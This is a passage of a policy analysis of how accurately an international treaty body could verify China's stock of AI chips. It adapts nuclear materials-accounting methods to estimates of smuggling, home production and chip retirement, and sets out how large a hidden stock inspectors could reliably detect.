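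A second ChinaTalk article, whose author worked separately, estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This is better evidence, but it includes the rented chips. Two estimates this vague can also agree by luck, since ChinaTalk's 90% range for the first runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Even a precise match would not show that the total was complete, because chips that nobody recorded would be missing from both figures. Errors can also cancel each other out. If officials left out 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled Blackwell chips and overstated the number of working Ascend chips by an equivalent amount, the total would still look correct. A government that wanted to cheat could also declare a total copied from Epoch AI's estimate.

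Between June 2025 and June 2026 the ministry's total rose from 788 to 2,185 exaflops, an increase of about 1.41 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of everything Chinese companies had ever made is less than two-thirds of that. Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s would account for half of the increase if they all reached China in time, and Chinese factories may have sped up. Officials may also have been adding existing data centres to the count. A treaty body would need to separate new chips from newly counted ones. Otherwise it could spend its time looking for huge imports that never happened, when the opening stock had been undercounted.

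### Two kinds of smuggling evidence

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. One uses evidence of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other uses evidence of chips being resold inside China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up the chips in cases from 2024 and 2025 indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine tenths of that total, and Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

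The allowance for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, and that was a quarter of the total, smugglers brought in 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if investigators had found 10% of the smuggling, and fewer than 190,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The guess of a quarter draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

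Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. In 2024 a *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the banned chips, and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Typical values are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its published figure for 2024, which also draws on the diversion evidence, is 169,000. For both years together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

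Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation, and got 660,000. The combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is proportionally narrower than either simulation's own interval. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two simulations' errors are independent, and some of the same smugglers appear on both lists. Epoch AI also can't tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 were the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The real uncertainty may therefore be somewhat larger than the interval.

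The resale method comes from an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In 2025 they estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used their figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which brought its total to 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates therefore share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They are also sensitive to the news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

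### The smallest hidden stock that would show

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations (sigma) wide. Epoch AI's interval is 1.31 million H100-equivalents wide, so sigma is about 400,000. Under the 3.3-sigma rule from nuclear safeguards, the smallest hidden stock that inspectors could reliably detect is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly two thirds of China's estimated total.

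That is only an approximation, because Epoch AI's distribution is lopsided. The interval extends 940,000 H100-equivalents above the median but only 370,000 below it. A government could therefore declare a stock equal to the median and still plausibly be hiding up to 940,000 H100-equivalents.

The other terms have errors too. Treating ChinaTalk's ranges in the same way gives a sigma of about 53,000 for legal imports and 164,000 for home production. The three errors combine as they do in a plutonium balance:

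√(400,000² + 164,000² + 53,000²) ≈ 436,000

The smallest detectable stock rises to 1.4 million. The gap of 420,000 at the end of 2025 is slightly less than one standard deviation, so it is no reason to suspect that China left anything out.

Even if all smuggling stopped, uncertainty about legal imports and home production would leave sigma at about 172,000, and a hidden stock of up to about 570,000 could still escape reliable detection. Both figures may be too low, because published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of two.

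### The same sum with serial numbers

If a treaty body tracked every chip by serial number, random clerical errors would hardly matter. If each of 4.9 million chips had an independent 1% chance of being missing from the records, the number missing would typically differ from the expected 49,000 by only about 220. The danger is a systematic error, such as a distributor whose sales never reach the database.

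No one has measured how large such an error would be, so the 0.5% used here is purely an assumption. For a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, it would give a sigma of 10,000, and the smallest detectable hidden stock would be about 33,000. That is one-fortieth of the smallest that the public estimates can detect.

But it would work only if records showed which chips were in China, and smugglers' records don't. The manufacturer's list would show a smuggled chip as sold to a buyer in Malaysia or Japan. Inspectors would have to look for it there to find out that it was missing, and its absence still wouldn't show that it was in China. If they had to find smuggled chips by elimination, the 0.5% would apply to the entire world's stock.

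| Records | Sigma (H100-equivalents) | Smallest detectable hidden stock |
|---|---|---|
| Public estimates, all terms | 436,000 | 1.4 million |
| Public estimates, if there were no smuggling | 172,000 | 570,000 |
| Serial numbers, 0.5% error on the world's 20 million | 100,000 | 330,000 |
| Serial numbers, 0.5% error on China's 2 million | 10,000 | 33,000 |

The world's stock has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. With a stock of 40 million, the figure in the third row would double to 660,000. To find chips hidden in China, a treaty body would therefore need good records in every country that buys many chips, including those that nobody suspects.

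### How many chips would matter

Nuclear inspectors use 8 kg of plutonium as their benchmark because a bomb needs a certain minimum amount. Chips have no such minimum, since a developer with half as many can usually do the same work in about twice the time. A treaty would therefore have to choose a number based on what it was trying to prevent.

One candidate is the 16-H100 reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. It may be a sensible rule for owners, but a national balance can't enforce it, because even the 33,000 in the best case above would be enough for about 2,000 clusters of that size.

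A large training run seems a more useful comparison. According to CAICT, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of the older A100s in 100 days. The two runs used similar amounts of computing, allowing for the A100's lower speed. The table shows how long it would take to repeat the Llama 3 run with various hidden stocks of chips, if their owner could link them as well as Meta did.

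| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 2 million | Time to repeat the Llama 3 run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0008% | 148 years |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 86 days |
| 33,000 | 1.7% | 26 days |
| 100,000 | 5% | 9 days |
| 1.3 million | 65% | 16 hours |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a treaty written now would probably be more concerned with larger training runs. But if it used 16,000 H100-equivalents as its benchmark, sigma would have to be below about 4,800, or 0.24% of China's stock. With the assumed serial-number records, sigma would be twice that limit.

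China had 52 AI computing facilities with at least 10,000 cards each in June 2026, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, a report by 古 and 杨 (2026) for the state broadcaster CCTV. The average Chinese chip in the balance equals about 0.42 of an H100, so a site with 10,000 of them has about 4,200 H100-equivalents. Eight such sites could be missing before the best-case balance reliably detected the loss.

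Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is less strict and thinks counting chips to within 5% would be enough for a minimal deal. For China, 5% is 100,000 H100-equivalents. If he means that inspectors should reliably detect a hidden stock of that size, sigma has to be about 30,000, or 1.5%. Serial-number records might achieve that, but public estimates are about 14 times too imprecise. If he means that sigma should be 5%, inspectors could not reliably detect a hidden stock until it reached 330,000.

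The case for 5% is strongest if a deal only slows both sides down. A cheat with 5% more chips than it declared would gain a small advantage over a rival that still had all of its own chips. But if a deal stopped large training runs altogether, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents might be the only ones in the world doing that work, and they could repeat the Llama 3 run in nine days. Scher and colleagues' argument that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips applies here. The number of chips in that 5% also grows with the stock, and 5% of a world total of 40 million would be 2 million, as many as China's entire expected stock.

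So 5% looks reasonable for a deal that limits growth but much too loose for one that bans large training runs. Whatever number the parties chose, they would have to lower it as developers learned to train the same models with less computing.

### Worn out, or written off

The expected stock of 2.03 million counts every chip China has ever acquired as still working. ChinaTalk acknowledges that it did not subtract chips that had burned out.

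Ordinary breakdowns would make little difference to the public estimates. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, China would lose some 9,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is tiny next to those estimates' sigma of 436,000 but nearly as large as the sigma of 10,000 for serial-number records. That rate is based on only about five replacements a year at one American supercomputing centre.

Smuggled chips may not last as long. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service them and it isn't clear how easily other engineers can repair them. A government could use this to justify claiming a higher failure rate. If it claimed that 3% of its chips failed each year and the true rate was 0.45%, it could hide about 51,000 H100-equivalents in one year, more than the 33,000 that inspectors could otherwise detect.

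Old chips create a bigger uncertainty. Before October 2023, China legally bought about 438,000 A100s, A800s, H800s and similar chips, equal to 217,000 H100s. By late 2026 all of them were more than three years old, and few were more than six. Since Nvidia chips typically last three to six years, China could plausibly claim to have scrapped nearly all of them or hardly any.

If every figure between zero and 217,000 is equally likely, sigma for this term alone is about 63,000. Combining it with the 10,000 for serial-number records raises the smallest detectable hidden stock from 33,000 to about 210,000, so one unverified line in the accounts would cancel most of the benefit of tracking every chip.

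Serial numbers could still narrow the range. The treaty body could ask for the numbers of all the chips a state claimed to have scrapped, then ask to see the remains or the recycler's records for a sample of them. A state that really had scrapped its chips might have neither, as Iraq found with its weapons. The body could publish a separate line for those chips, labeled "reported scrapped, not verified", with the most computing they could provide if they still worked. That amount should shrink as the chips age, and by October 2029 even the newest of the 438,000 will be six years old.
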